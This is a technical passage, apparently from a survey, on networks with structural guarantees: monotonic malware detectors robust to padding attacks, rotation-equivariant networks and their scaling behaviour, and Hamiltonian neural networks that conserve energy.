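Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic function of suitably processed features. Their proof has a gap, because it ranks programs by the detector's score, while their definition of robustness protects only the verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, padding could lower a robust detector's score from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the verdict. Ranking programs by verdict instead fixes the proof.

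Any robust detector can be rewritten as a single processed feature followed by a monotonic classifier. The feature is the detector's verdict, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". Because the detector is robust, no change on the attacker's list turns a 1 into a 0, so the feature respects the order. The final classifier returns the feature unchanged, which makes it monotonic, and the combination gives the same verdict as the original detector on every program.

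It follows that monotonicity does not by itself make a detector less accurate. Whatever accuracy some robust detector can reach, a monotonic classifier can reach as well, if it has the right features. But the proof is no help in finding them, since the processed feature it uses is the verdict of a finished robust detector. (Anyone who wanted a monotonic detector of harm or deceit would have the same problem.)

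Sometimes people can work out better features by thinking about the attacker. If the attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one, the count of the original function falls, which breaks the order, but the combined count of both functions stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, a network designed to learn such combinations from 1,033 examples of altered programs. Its first layer forms weighted sums of the standard features, and training penalizes any sum that falls when the example programs are altered. The rest of the network is monotonic. ERDALT withstood the attacks for 96.0% of the programs and had an AUC of 93.0%, slightly better than the ordinary network's 91.6%. Its robustness is proven only if the examples include every effect that the attacker's changes can have on the features.

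### The price in 2018

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues chose order-respecting features by hand, before the theorem existed, for the decision-tree classifier in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). For each of 13 categories of features, they considered which way an attacker could easily change it. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses that a program contacts. The theorem explains why such features are useless. If the attacker can turn P into Q and Q back into P, any feature that respects the order must have the same value for both.

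They redefined other features to fit. An attacker can easily remove a well-known company's digital signature from a program but can hardly obtain one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. Attackers who use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, can switch to another but have reasons to keep using some packer. They therefore replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for "any packer".

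On programs collected between 2011 and 2014, an ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of the malware and flagged 0.9% of the harmless programs. The monotonic classifier caught 61.9% and flagged 1.0%. Incer and colleagues called the difference the cost of security, although some of it must come from the features they dropped.

They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one did. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the pair caught 73% of the malware. The monotonic classifier caught 56% by itself, and padding could not undo those detections. Only the other classifier caught the remaining 17%, so an attacker could still hope to get those programs past the detector.

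Microsoft added monotonic models to its antivirus software in late 2018, alongside unconstrained ones. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but each month one of them protects about 200,000 devices from malware that no other model catches. Some of the malware that Microsoft sees carries valid certificates that attackers obtained by posing as legitimate businesses, so the monotonic models ignore certificates. If a defender had assumed that attackers could not get certificates, the proof of the model's robustness would still have been correct, but it would not have covered attackers who add one.

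Microsoft uses another learned model to combine its models' verdicts. With this setup, the guarantee extends to the final verdict only if the monotonic model's alarm is enough by itself to flag a file as malware. Otherwise, an attacker can pad the file to lower the other models' scores until the combined verdict is benign.

### Constraining part of a network

Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, which lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%. Padding got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the constrained one, although the theory predicted none. Those few got through because the network extended every file to a fixed length with a special filler value, which it had learned to treat as weak evidence of malware. Added content replaced some of the filler and so removed some of that evidence.

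*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) identified a more general fault in the same design. The network uses a learned table to convert each byte value into a list of numbers. Even if all these numbers are non-negative, they may decrease from one byte value to the next. The table's output then doesn't always rise with its input, and non-negative weights in the later layers cannot correct that.

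Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer in their experiments, but they argued that constraining the last layer was enough as long as its inputs were never negative. They reasoned that the earlier layers only compute new features, to which the last layer applies a simple monotonic rule. Gimenez and colleagues' theorem, however, requires those features to respect the order too.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested this on 224,965 Android apps from Google's store. They represented each app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it uses. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and then updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. After six months of tuning, they measured the results over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. The strongest of their five simulated attackers knew everything about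 the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

About a tenth of the apps were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time. Herzog and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

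Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector flags 80 apps, 40 of which are malicious. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is 44.4%. A detector that never flags an app has an F1 of zero.

A standard, unconstrained network had an F1 of 37.5. Making every weight non-negative stopped all evasion but reduced F1 to 13.1. Constraining only the last layer was worse than using no constraint, because it reduced F1 to 17.5 and the strongest attacker still got all of the detected malware through.

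The failure occurs because the first layer can cancel evidence of malware before it reaches the last layer, even when the last layer's weight is positive. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer adds 4 for a suspicious string and subtracts 3 for each harmless one, and that the last layer multiplies the result by 2. A malicious app with one suspicious string and no harmless ones scores 8. Adding one harmless string lowers the neuron's total to 1 and the score to 2. Adding a second lowers the total to −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the score is also 0.

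Kargarnovin and colleagues found the same with a two-part detector. The first part processes a map of which functions in a program call which others, and the second classifies the result. The detector needed non-negative weights in both parts to be robust.

### A free encoder with a constrained head

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, is monotonic even though most of its weights can be positive or negative. These weights are in an encoder, which turns each string into 200 numbers. The detector then keeps the largest value in each position across all the strings (max-pooling). The last part, the head, multiplies the 200 results by non-negative weights and adds them up.

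In the example, max-pooling takes the largest of 4, −3 and −3, which is 4, however many harmless strings the attacker adds. In general, if S is the set of strings in the app and A is the set that the attacker adds, then in every position

max over S and A together ≥ max over S

The encoder needs no constraint because it processes each string separately, so adding a string doesn't change the numbers for the others. (An encoder that read all the strings together would lose this property.) Adding strings therefore can't lower any of the pooled numbers, and only the head needs a constraint. If the head is unconstrained, padding still works because it can raise the pooled numbers that the head counts as signs of a harmless app.

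MalSets had an F1 of 38.4, slightly higher than the unconstrained standard network's, and no attacker got any detected malware past it. The same design with an unconstrained head had an F1 of 48.1, but the strongest attacker evaded it in 96.5% of cases.

Summing the encoder's outputs in MalSets is also a safe alternative to max-pooling, because the outputs are never negative and adding more strings can therefore never lower the totals. When Herzog and colleagues tried this, again no attack succeeded, but F1 fell to 36.3. They explain that many weak signs can add up to as much as one strong sign, so a large harmless app may look suspicious merely because it contains so many strings.

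Most of the improvement over 13.1 must then come from other changes. MalSets starts with a general text encoder, which can process strings that did not exist when the detector was trained. The standard network uses a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covers only about 27% of the strings in a typical app from the test period. But a max-pooling network with a monotonic head reached 36.9 on the fixed list, so the ability to process new strings is not the main reason for the improvement. Herzog and colleagues also trained their designs with a different procedure. When they trained MalSets with the old one, its F1 in the tuning months fell from 76.9 to 65.8, so the improvement probably does not come from the architecture alone.

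Whether the guarantee is worth ten points of F1 depends on how often attackers use padding and how quickly the defenders can learn from it. Herzog and colleagues compared the two heads in several situations:

| Situation | F1, unconstrained head | F1, monotonic head |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Attacker pads malware, and padded apps never enter the training data | 2.3 | 38.4 |
| Attacker pads malware, and padded apps enter the monthly updates | 36.7 | 38.4 |
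| Attacker also tries to keep padded apps from being chosen for labelling | 30.3 | 38.4 |

Retraining the unconstrained detector every month recovers most of the performance it loses. Its F1 score then comes within two points of the monotonic detector's, if the attacker does nothing to avoid the analysts who label the apps. The case for the guarantee is much stronger when labels arrive late or not at all.

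### Outside the guarantee

A monotonic detector can never lower a program's score because of evidence that the program is harmless, even when that evidence is genuine. If a harmless app contains every string in a malicious one, plus others that would reassure an analyst, the detector must still give the harmless app at least as high a score. It therefore cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of the malware when the detector uses the fixed list of 10,000 strings, 14% with a list of 100,000, and 3% when it uses every string. Better features can thus remove much of the conflict, as we would expect from the converse theorem.

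The guarantee also applies only to malware that the detector would have flagged before the padding. It doesn't keep the detector accurate as new kinds of malware appear. In the six months used for tuning, immediately after the training year, MalSets' F1 was 76.9, twice its average over the following 30 months. The tuning accounts for some of that difference, but the detector became much less accurate while its guarantee still held.

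An attacker who can remove or disguise the suspicious parts of a program without breaking it may be able to lower its score. Herzog and colleagues treat removal as an open problem.

An attacker who poisons the training data with misleading examples can get around the guarantee but cannot remove it. If the attacker plants harmless apps that contain suspicious strings, training may reduce the weight of those strings to almost nothing. The detector then fails to flag malware that contains them, so the attacker doesn't need to pad it.

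## Equivariant networks and what scale does to their advantage

MalSets gives an app the same score whatever the order of its strings, because it takes the largest of several numbers, which doesn't depend on their order. Adding strings is a one-way change, and a monotonic network fixes the direction in which the score may move in response. A reordering can be undone by another reordering, so a score that may never fall when strings are reordered has to stay the same. Rotating a molecule and shifting an image are also reversible, and researchers have built networks that respond to these changes in a fixed way.

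### Groups and convolution

A set of transformations forms a group if it includes doing nothing, the reverse of each of its members, and the result of performing any two of them in succession. The rotations of a flat figure by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. The rotations of an object in space form an infinite group. A function f is equivariant to a group if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every g in the group, where g·x is the input after the transformation g. Rotating the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then rotating the output. If the output doesn't change at all, so that f(g·x) = f(x), the function is invariant. The forces on a molecule's atoms are equivariant because they turn with the molecule, and its energy is invariant.

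The best-known equivariant operation is convolution, which image networks use to detect a pattern wherever it appears. Take a row of five pixels joined end to end, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. Let each output be a pixel minus its left neighbour:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 3, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2, −5, 0 |
| Shifted one place right | 0, 0, 3, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 2, −5 |

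The output has also moved one place to the right, because every position uses the same weights, 1 and −1. This is called weight sharing. If the third position doubled its own pixel before subtracting, the outputs would be 0, 3, 7, −5, 0 and 0, 0, 6, 2, −5, and the second would not be a shifted copy of the first. An unrestricted layer from five pixels to five outputs has 25 weights, and sharing reduces that to at most five. Training can give those five any values without breaking the symmetry. A chain of such layers is also equivariant, and taking the largest output at the end (3 in both rows) makes the result invariant.

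The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts of a closed row. A real photograph has edges, so an object can move out of it. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotation, so a network that recognises a cat anywhere in a picture may still fail on a cat that is upside down.

### Averaging a network over a group

Another construction works with any network. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) fed every rotated copy of an input through one shared network and averaged the outputs. Suppose the network is h(x, y) = ReLU(x + 2y) and the group is the four quarter-turns. Rotating (2, 1) gives (−1, 2), (−2, −1) and (1, −2). For these four points, h gives 4, 3, 0 and 0, which average 1.75. Starting from (−1, 2) gives the same four points in a different order, so the average is still 1.75, although h alone gives 4 for (2, 1) and 3 for (−1, 2).

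A turn of 45 degrees isn't in the group. It takes (2, 1) to about (0.71, 2.12), and the network's average output over the quarter-turns of that point is 1.41. So the averaged network is exactly invariant to four rotations, but invariance isn't guaranteed for the angles in between.

When the output should turn with the input, each answer has to be turned back before averaging. For a group of n transformations this gives

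f(x) = (1/n) · Σ g⁻¹·h(g·x)

where g⁻¹ reverses g. The method needs n runs of the network, which is impossible for the infinite group of rotations in space. Designers of molecular models therefore often use layers that are themselves equivariant. In a simple version, the force on an atom is a sum over its neighbours, and each neighbour contributes φ(d) times the arrow that joins the two atoms, where d is their distance and φ is any network. Rotating the molecule leaves the distances unchanged and turns the arrows, so the predicted force turns too, whatever φ has learned.

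### The same error at every angle

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves what this buys. Let y be the true output for x, and suppose that the true output also turns with the input. The error on a rotated input is then

‖f(g·x) − g·y‖ = ‖g·f(x) − g·y‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖

The first step uses equivariance, and the second uses the fact that rotation doesn't change lengths. Neither step depends on the values of the weights, so the architecture itself guarantees the result. If the model's output is correct for a molecule in one orientation, it is correct in every orientation.

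An equivariant network that handles an object wrongly in one orientation is equally wrong in all of them. Wang trained networks to predict changes in three-dimensional point clouds, using only a limited range of orientations. The equivariant network's error was the same at every angle, while the error of a larger, unconstrained network rose about seventeenfold in orientations absent from training. But the equivariant network's squared error was still 43% of the squared error from predicting no change, and the unconstrained networks generally fitted the training orientations at least as well.

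The proof doesn't apply to a new kind of molecule, because it isn't a rotated copy of an old one. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three models to predict the energies and forces in materials: one invariant to rotation, one equivariant, and one with no built-in rotation symmetry. They trained the models on different selections from a pool of 1.16 million structures. All three models tended to make larger errors when the chemical elements in the training selection matched those in the test materials less closely, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.89. The equivariant model usually beat the invariant one, but it did worse when trained on some selections of 10,000 structures.

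Small errors per atom can also make a large simulation badly wrong. Chemists use such models to simulate how a material's atoms move, and hope that the simulation visits each arrangement about as often as nature does. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) proves that a model can respect all the symmetries, have a tiny error per atom, and still visit almost entirely the wrong arrangements in a large system. Local errors could add up to this. For example, if each of 10,000 atoms independently had a 0.1% chance of being somewhere it should never be, nearly every snapshot would contain a misplaced atom. Ananth and Yue constructed worst cases and do not claim that any existing model fails in this way.

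### Learning a symmetry from transformed copies

The main alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on transformed copies of the examples. The number of copies needed depends on the symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate for models of atomic forces. It assumes that an atom's important neighbours lie within about 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the forces change appreciably over 0.1 ångström. Covering a sphere of radius 4 ångströms at that resolution takes 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 rotated copies. That is feasible, especially as large data sets already contain similar atomic surroundings in many orientations.

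It is much harder for a network to learn that the order of the atoms doesn't matter than to learn rotational symmetry, because thirty neighbours can appear in 30! orders, or about 3 × 10³². No finite number of shifted copies teaches a network to ignore where in space a molecule is. Nearly all modern models of this type therefore build in both reordering and translation symmetry, including those their designers call unconstrained. The ordinary transformer in Brehmer and colleagues' comparison also had built-in symmetry under reordering. The dispute about scale is therefore mainly about rotations, which are relatively easy to learn.

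Even then, the architecture may be partly responsible. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes. It learned to ignore rotations, shifts and changes of size from a limited number of transformed copies, and this generalized to larger transformations than it was trained on. It had much more difficulty with transformations that distort angles, such as shears.

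They trace the difference for rotations to attention, which scores each pair of points x and y by xᵀBy, where B is a matrix learned in training. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotating both points together changes neither. The transformer doesn't have rotation symmetry built in, but it can get close with a simple setting of its weights. A transformer that learns rotations easily may not learn other symmetries as easily.

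### The bitter lesson and AlphaFold 3

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the general case against building human knowledge into AI systems. It argues that researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition spent years encoding such knowledge, which helped at first but later held them back. General methods that used more computation, mostly search and learning, overtook their approaches. Sutton advises against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and wants systems to discover such things themselves.

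Yet Sutton credits modern computer vision networks with using "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is a built-in symmetry, so the essay does not show that all such structure loses. The chess and Go examples also differ from physics, because human advice about good moves is incomplete and sometimes wrong, while the laws that govern an isolated molecule are the same in every direction. A rotation-equivariant class of functions therefore still contains the true one, so the case against equivariance in chemistry has to be about speed, convenience or ease of training.

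AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is the most prominent example supporting Sutton's view. It predicts the joint structure of proteins, DNA, drugs and other molecules. AlphaFold 2 had an equivariant final stage, which gave each amino acid its own frame of reference. Removing most of this complicated stage had reduced accuracy only slightly, and the frames were awkward to extend to every kind of molecule. So Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced it with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The module works on raw coordinates, which are randomly rotated and shifted during training. The team found that the architecture did not need equivariance and left it out for simplicity.

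AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate than earlier tools at several tasks, so it didn't need equivariance to succeed. It is harder to say whether an equivariant version would have been better, because the design changed in many other ways. Most of the network also never handles coordinates. It works on a table of relations between pairs of molecular parts, and rotation matters only in the last stage.

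Apple's later protein model, *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), went further. It used standard transformer blocks, with up to three billion parameters, and was trained on randomly rotated structures. It was competitive with the leading specialised models. But it learned largely from about nine million structures predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2, so it may have gained some of the benefit of equivariance through its training data.

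Pearl, a model from the company Genesis Molecular AI, reintroduced equivariance in its diffusion module. In *Pearl*, Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) tested how often at least one of five predictions was physically possible and placed a drug-like molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in a protein. On one public benchmark, Pearl succeeded in 85.2% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 74.4%. But Pearl also had a large synthetic data set and a new training procedure, and Dobles and colleagues only hypothesise that the equivariant module contributed to the improvement. On 111 structures from the company's own projects, chosen to differ from the public training data, Pearl's success rate fell to 62.0%.

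### What the scaling studies measured

Controlled comparisons are more informative than rival products. Researchers have trained both kinds of network with increasing amounts of compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and fitted a power law to the lowest loss that each amount C could achieve:

L = F / C^γ

F sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ determines how fast the loss falls. If built-in symmetry only lowers F, its advantage stays a constant factor at every scale. If it raises γ, the advantage grows with scale. Sutton's prediction would come true only if the equivariant network had a lower γ, so that the ordinary network eventually overtook it.

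Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design at predicting how rigid objects fall and collide. Each network received the positions of three to ten objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next. The compute budget, C, ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The fitted laws for the loss were 1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one. The equivariant network had roughly half the loss of the ordinary one at every budget.

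At the ordinary transformer's exponent, halving the loss takes about thirteen times as much compute, so this is a large advantage. It may be much smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. The ordinary transformer's slightly higher exponent is weak evidence for Sutton's side, since the confidence intervals overlap. If the two curves are extrapolated, they meet only near 10²⁷ FLOPs, eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

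They also held compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct training data. The equivariant network's lead grew as the amount of data fell. Data augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes over a small data set, with new random transformations each time. When the transformer saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead at equal compute.

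Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows. They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces from 34 million molecular structures:

| Network | What it uses to handle rotation | Compute exponent γ | Fall in loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | nothing built in | 0.142 | 28% |
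| EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

In a message-passing network, the network repeatedly updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. The exponents rise in the same order for data alone, from 0.31 to 0.75, and for the number of parameters, from 0.28 to 0.82. The gaps also widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical hardware, so the widening does not depend on counting theoretical operations.

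Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say the table is ordered by increasing equivariance, and conclude that designers shouldn't leave symmetry for the model to discover. But the last three networks are all equivariant to rotations by construction. Going from no symmetry to EGNN raises the exponent by only 0.03, while going from EGNN to eSEN raises it by 0.23. Most of the improvement must therefore come from what the features can represent, such as angles between several atoms, and not from guaranteed equivariance itself. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh find the effect surprisingly large, since rotations account for only three of the roughly 3n numbers that describe n atoms. However, researchers developed eSEN's features by working out which calculations respect rotation, so the symmetry may have helped indirectly.

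### A penalty in place of an architecture

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a soft constraint. They gave the basic network an extra loss term, which measured its errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network learned slightly more from each example, but the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each step took six times as much compute, because the network processed the five copies as well as the original. At equal compute, its loss was therefore nearly 30% higher than without the extra term.

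This is a fair test of one kind of penalty, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that other penalties might scale differently. Their penalty is close to ordinary augmentation because it compares each rotated prediction with the rotated correct answer. When they trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the exponent of 0.14, but the gap to eSEN still widened as compute increased. Averaging the basic network's predictions over rotations after training lowered its loss by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged.

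### An unconstrained model draws level

The basic network in that study was a weak example of an unconstrained design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh wanted to include plain transformers but found their training unstable at larger sizes. PET, a model by Bigi and colleagues, uses a transformer to process each atom's surroundings and has no built-in rotation symmetry. With 730 million parameters, it had an F1 score of 0.924 at identifying stable materials, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the network with the best exponent in the table above. PET was clearly better at predicting how the atoms vibrate.

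On a standard collection of small molecules, a PET model with 190 million parameters predicted energies more accurately than eSEN on all seven subsets, and forces more accurately on five. PET trained for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, which Bigi and colleagues attribute to having to learn the symmetries. They estimate that the total compute was about the same, because each pass used less compute.

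So exact rotation symmetry isn't necessary for the best accuracy when data are plentiful. This is consistent with the fitted exponents, which describe particular networks over a particular range, but it shows that one can't assume the exponent of a basic message-passing network applies to all networks without built-in rotation symmetry. In the comparison of similar transformers, equivariance reduced loss by a factor of about two, and better engineering can make up a difference of that size.

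### Nearly symmetric and exactly symmetric

An accurate unconstrained model may break the symmetry so slightly that its average error hardly changes. An exactly equivariant model satisfies f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group, up to rounding error. This is the difference between a soft and a hard constraint. Tests on random rotations can show that an unconstrained model's violations are usually small, but they cannot rule out a large violation on an untested molecule. Further training on molecules in a single orientation could also weaken a learned symmetry.

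For a small group, anyone can turn a nearly symmetric network into an exactly symmetric one by averaging. Adly trained an ordinary network on all rotated copies of two-dimensional points. When it received only one copy of each test point, it never reached the target accuracy of 80% in cases where the equivariant network did. When Adly averaged its outputs over the rotations in testing as well, its results were identical to the equivariant network's, because the two were now computing the same thing. (In the same small study, averaging over the wrong rotations was worse than not averaging.)

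Averaging over many independently trained networks also helps. Infinitely many networks trained with augmentation are exactly equivariant on average. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) builds on this result to study Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. It derives conditions under which augmentation makes these networks exactly equivariant, and bounds on the equivariance error.

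Wang tested how close augmentation comes in practice by training networks on rotated copies from the whole group. Their error in the worst unfamiliar orientation was 1.06 to 1.46 times their error in the familiar ones, which for many purposes is close enough to the equivariant networks' ratio of exactly 1. When Wang fed each prediction into the next, the equivariant network's violations of the symmetry stayed below one part in a million however long the sequence was, while those of a network trained without rotated copies grew with every step.

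In some calculations, even a very small violation of equivariance changes the outcome. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium, whose atoms can form a cubic crystal. A quarter-turn about any of the cube's three axes leaves the crystal unchanged, so g·x = x, and an equivariant model must give f(x) = f(g·x) = g·f(x). Its prediction must therefore also be unchanged by each turn, so the predicted stress is equal along all three axes. A program that adjusts the crystal until the forces balance then leaves it cubic.

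PET's predicted stresses differed slightly between the axes. The cubic form of titanium is unstable in such calculations, so this was enough to push the crystal into another structure. Averaging the predictions over a grid of rotations delayed the change but did not prevent it. Of 256,963 other starting structures, 70% kept their symmetry by a strict test and 88% by a looser one.

Bigi and colleagues point out that the drift can be useful because it leads away from unstable structures where an equivariant model would stay trapped. A physicist who wants to study the cubic crystal itself needs the exact symmetry and can restore it by removing every predicted force that the crystal's symmetry forbids.

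## Hamiltonian networks and the energy they conserve

A model whose predicted forces rotate correctly with a molecule can still simulate a molecule that heats up with no source of energy. The total energy of an isolated system without friction stays constant, but small errors in a simulation can add up until the simulated energy is far off. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) proposed an architecture that keeps one energy-like quantity constant by construction.

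### One function for the whole motion

The design comes from a nineteenth-century formulation of mechanics, which describes a system by its positions q and its momenta p (mass times velocity). A single function H(q, p), the Hamiltonian, gives the energy of every state, and its slopes determine the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here ∂H/∂p is the slope of H when only p changes, and ∂H/∂q is its slope when only q changes. A plain network would take q and p and output their rates of change directly. A Hamiltonian network outputs only the number H. The program differentiates H to get the rates, and training adjusts the weights until those rates match the measured ones.

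Along any path that the network predicts, H changes at the rate

dH/dt = ∂H/∂q · dq/dt + ∂H/∂p · dp/dt

= ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q = 0

The two terms cancel for any function H, so H stays constant over time whatever the weights are. If we picture H as the height of the land on a map with axes q and p, the motion follows a contour line.

For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, H = (q² + p²)/2, and the equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. If someone pulls the mass out to q = 1 and lets go, H starts at 0.5, and the path on the map is a circle of radius 1. When the mass first passes the centre, p = −1 and H is still 0.5, because all the energy of the stretched spring has become energy of motion.

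### Conserving the wrong quantity

Now suppose that training underestimates the stiffness and the network learns H = (0.81q² + p²)/2. From the same starting point, this learned energy is 0.405. The network conserves it exactly, so p² is 0.81 when the mass reaches the centre. The true energy, however, falls by 19%, from 0.5 at the start to 0.405 at the centre, and recovers as the mass moves back out.

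Greydanus and colleagues say that their networks conserve a quantity very close to the total energy, but not exactly equal to it. Part of the difference is a constant, which is harmless because adding a constant to H does not change the motion. Training compares only slopes, so it cannot determine this constant. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Khoo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets it by fixing the value of H at one chosen state. A bigger problem is that small errors in the slope can add up to a large error in H. If the learned slope is too high by 0.01 all along a path of length 100, learned and true energies that match at the start will differ by 1 at the end.

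Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, give an exact formula for what happens to the true energy. It changes at the rate

Σ v · (F_learned − F_true)

where v is the velocity of each particle and F the force on it. In the spring example, the learned force pulls the mass inwards too weakly, so the mass arrives at the centre with too little energy. Kang and colleagues tested an oscillator whose true stiffness was 1.18 with a model that assumed 1, and corrected the model's force from time to time by measuring the true one. They calculated the model's motion exactly, and the true energy still rose by an average of 52% over sixteen runs. (The corrections kept changing the model, so it had no single energy to conserve over a whole run. With one fixed model, the true energy would have gone up and down as it does for the spring.)

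The guarantee therefore applies to the learned energy, and it extends to the real energy only as far as the two agree. The same would be true of a network that conserved or limited a learned measure of harm.

### Errors from taking steps

The proof also assumes continuous motion, while a computer calculates motion in steps. The simplest method multiplies each rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to the current state. With a step of 0.1, the spring goes from q = 1, p = 0 to q = 1, p = −0.1, which raises H from 0.5 to 0.505. Each further step raises H by another 1%. After 100 steps, which cover less than two full swings, the energy is 2.7 times its initial value, even though the formula for H is correct.

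A small change to the program prevents this: it updates the momentum first, then uses the new momentum to update the position. The quantity q² + p² − 0.1qp then stays exactly constant, and the true energy never moves more than about 5% from its starting value. Physicists call such methods symplectic, which means they preserve areas on the map of q and p. They conserve a slightly altered energy, known as a shadow Hamiltonian. *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that no method with a fixed step can preserve both the true energy and the symplectic structure, unless it reproduces the exact solution.

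If a network is trained through a symplectic integrator, it learns to compensate for the error from the integrator's time steps. *Deep Hamiltonian networks based on symplectic integrators* (2020) proves that some shifted Hamiltonian then fits the training data perfectly, and finds in experiments that the networks conserve this shifted Hamiltonian rather than the original. Choudhary and colleagues calculated the shift after training and corrected for it, which brought the learned Hamiltonian closer to the true one.

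Adding a symplectic method to a finished network can also increase the energy error. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) tried this with a popular method whose guarantee requires H to be a function of q plus a function of p. Their network's H did not have that form. The energy error reached 0.00077, compared with an average of 0.00022 for a general-purpose method.

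### Five tasks from 2019

Greydanus and colleagues compared Hamiltonian and plain networks on a spring, an ideal pendulum, a real pendulum, two bodies in orbit, and simulated images of a pendulum. For the spring, each network trained on 25 noisy paths of 30 observations. The test loss measures errors in the predicted rates of change, and the energy error measures how far the true energy strays over a long simulation (both in thousandths):

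| Task | Test loss, plain | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, plain | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Pendulum images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The Hamiltonian network and the plain network predicted the spring's next moment equally well, but the plain network's energy error was about 450 times as large. The Hamiltonian network's advantage was much smaller for the ideal pendulum. When it was given images of a pendulum, it first had to reduce each pair of frames to two numbers that could serve as q and p, and an extra loss term encouraged one of them to behave like the rate of change of the other. The architecture therefore enforced the conservation law, but training only encouraged the law's variables to correspond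 to the pendulum.

The real pendulum lost energy to friction, which a Hamiltonian network cannot represent. The Hamiltonian network's test loss was nearly three times the plain network's, and it wrongly predicted that the pendulum's energy would stay roughly constant. Greydanus and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and say that friction would need a separate model.

Kemunto and colleagues repeated the pendulum comparison in 2026 with more careful controls. Both networks had about 8,600 weights, trained on the same simulated paths and used the same integration method. Over about sixteen swings, the plain network's energy error kept growing, while the Hamiltonian network's levelled off within the first swing. By the end, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was 42 times smaller than the plain network's, and its squared error in the predicted path was 15.8 times smaller.

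### Taking the architecture apart

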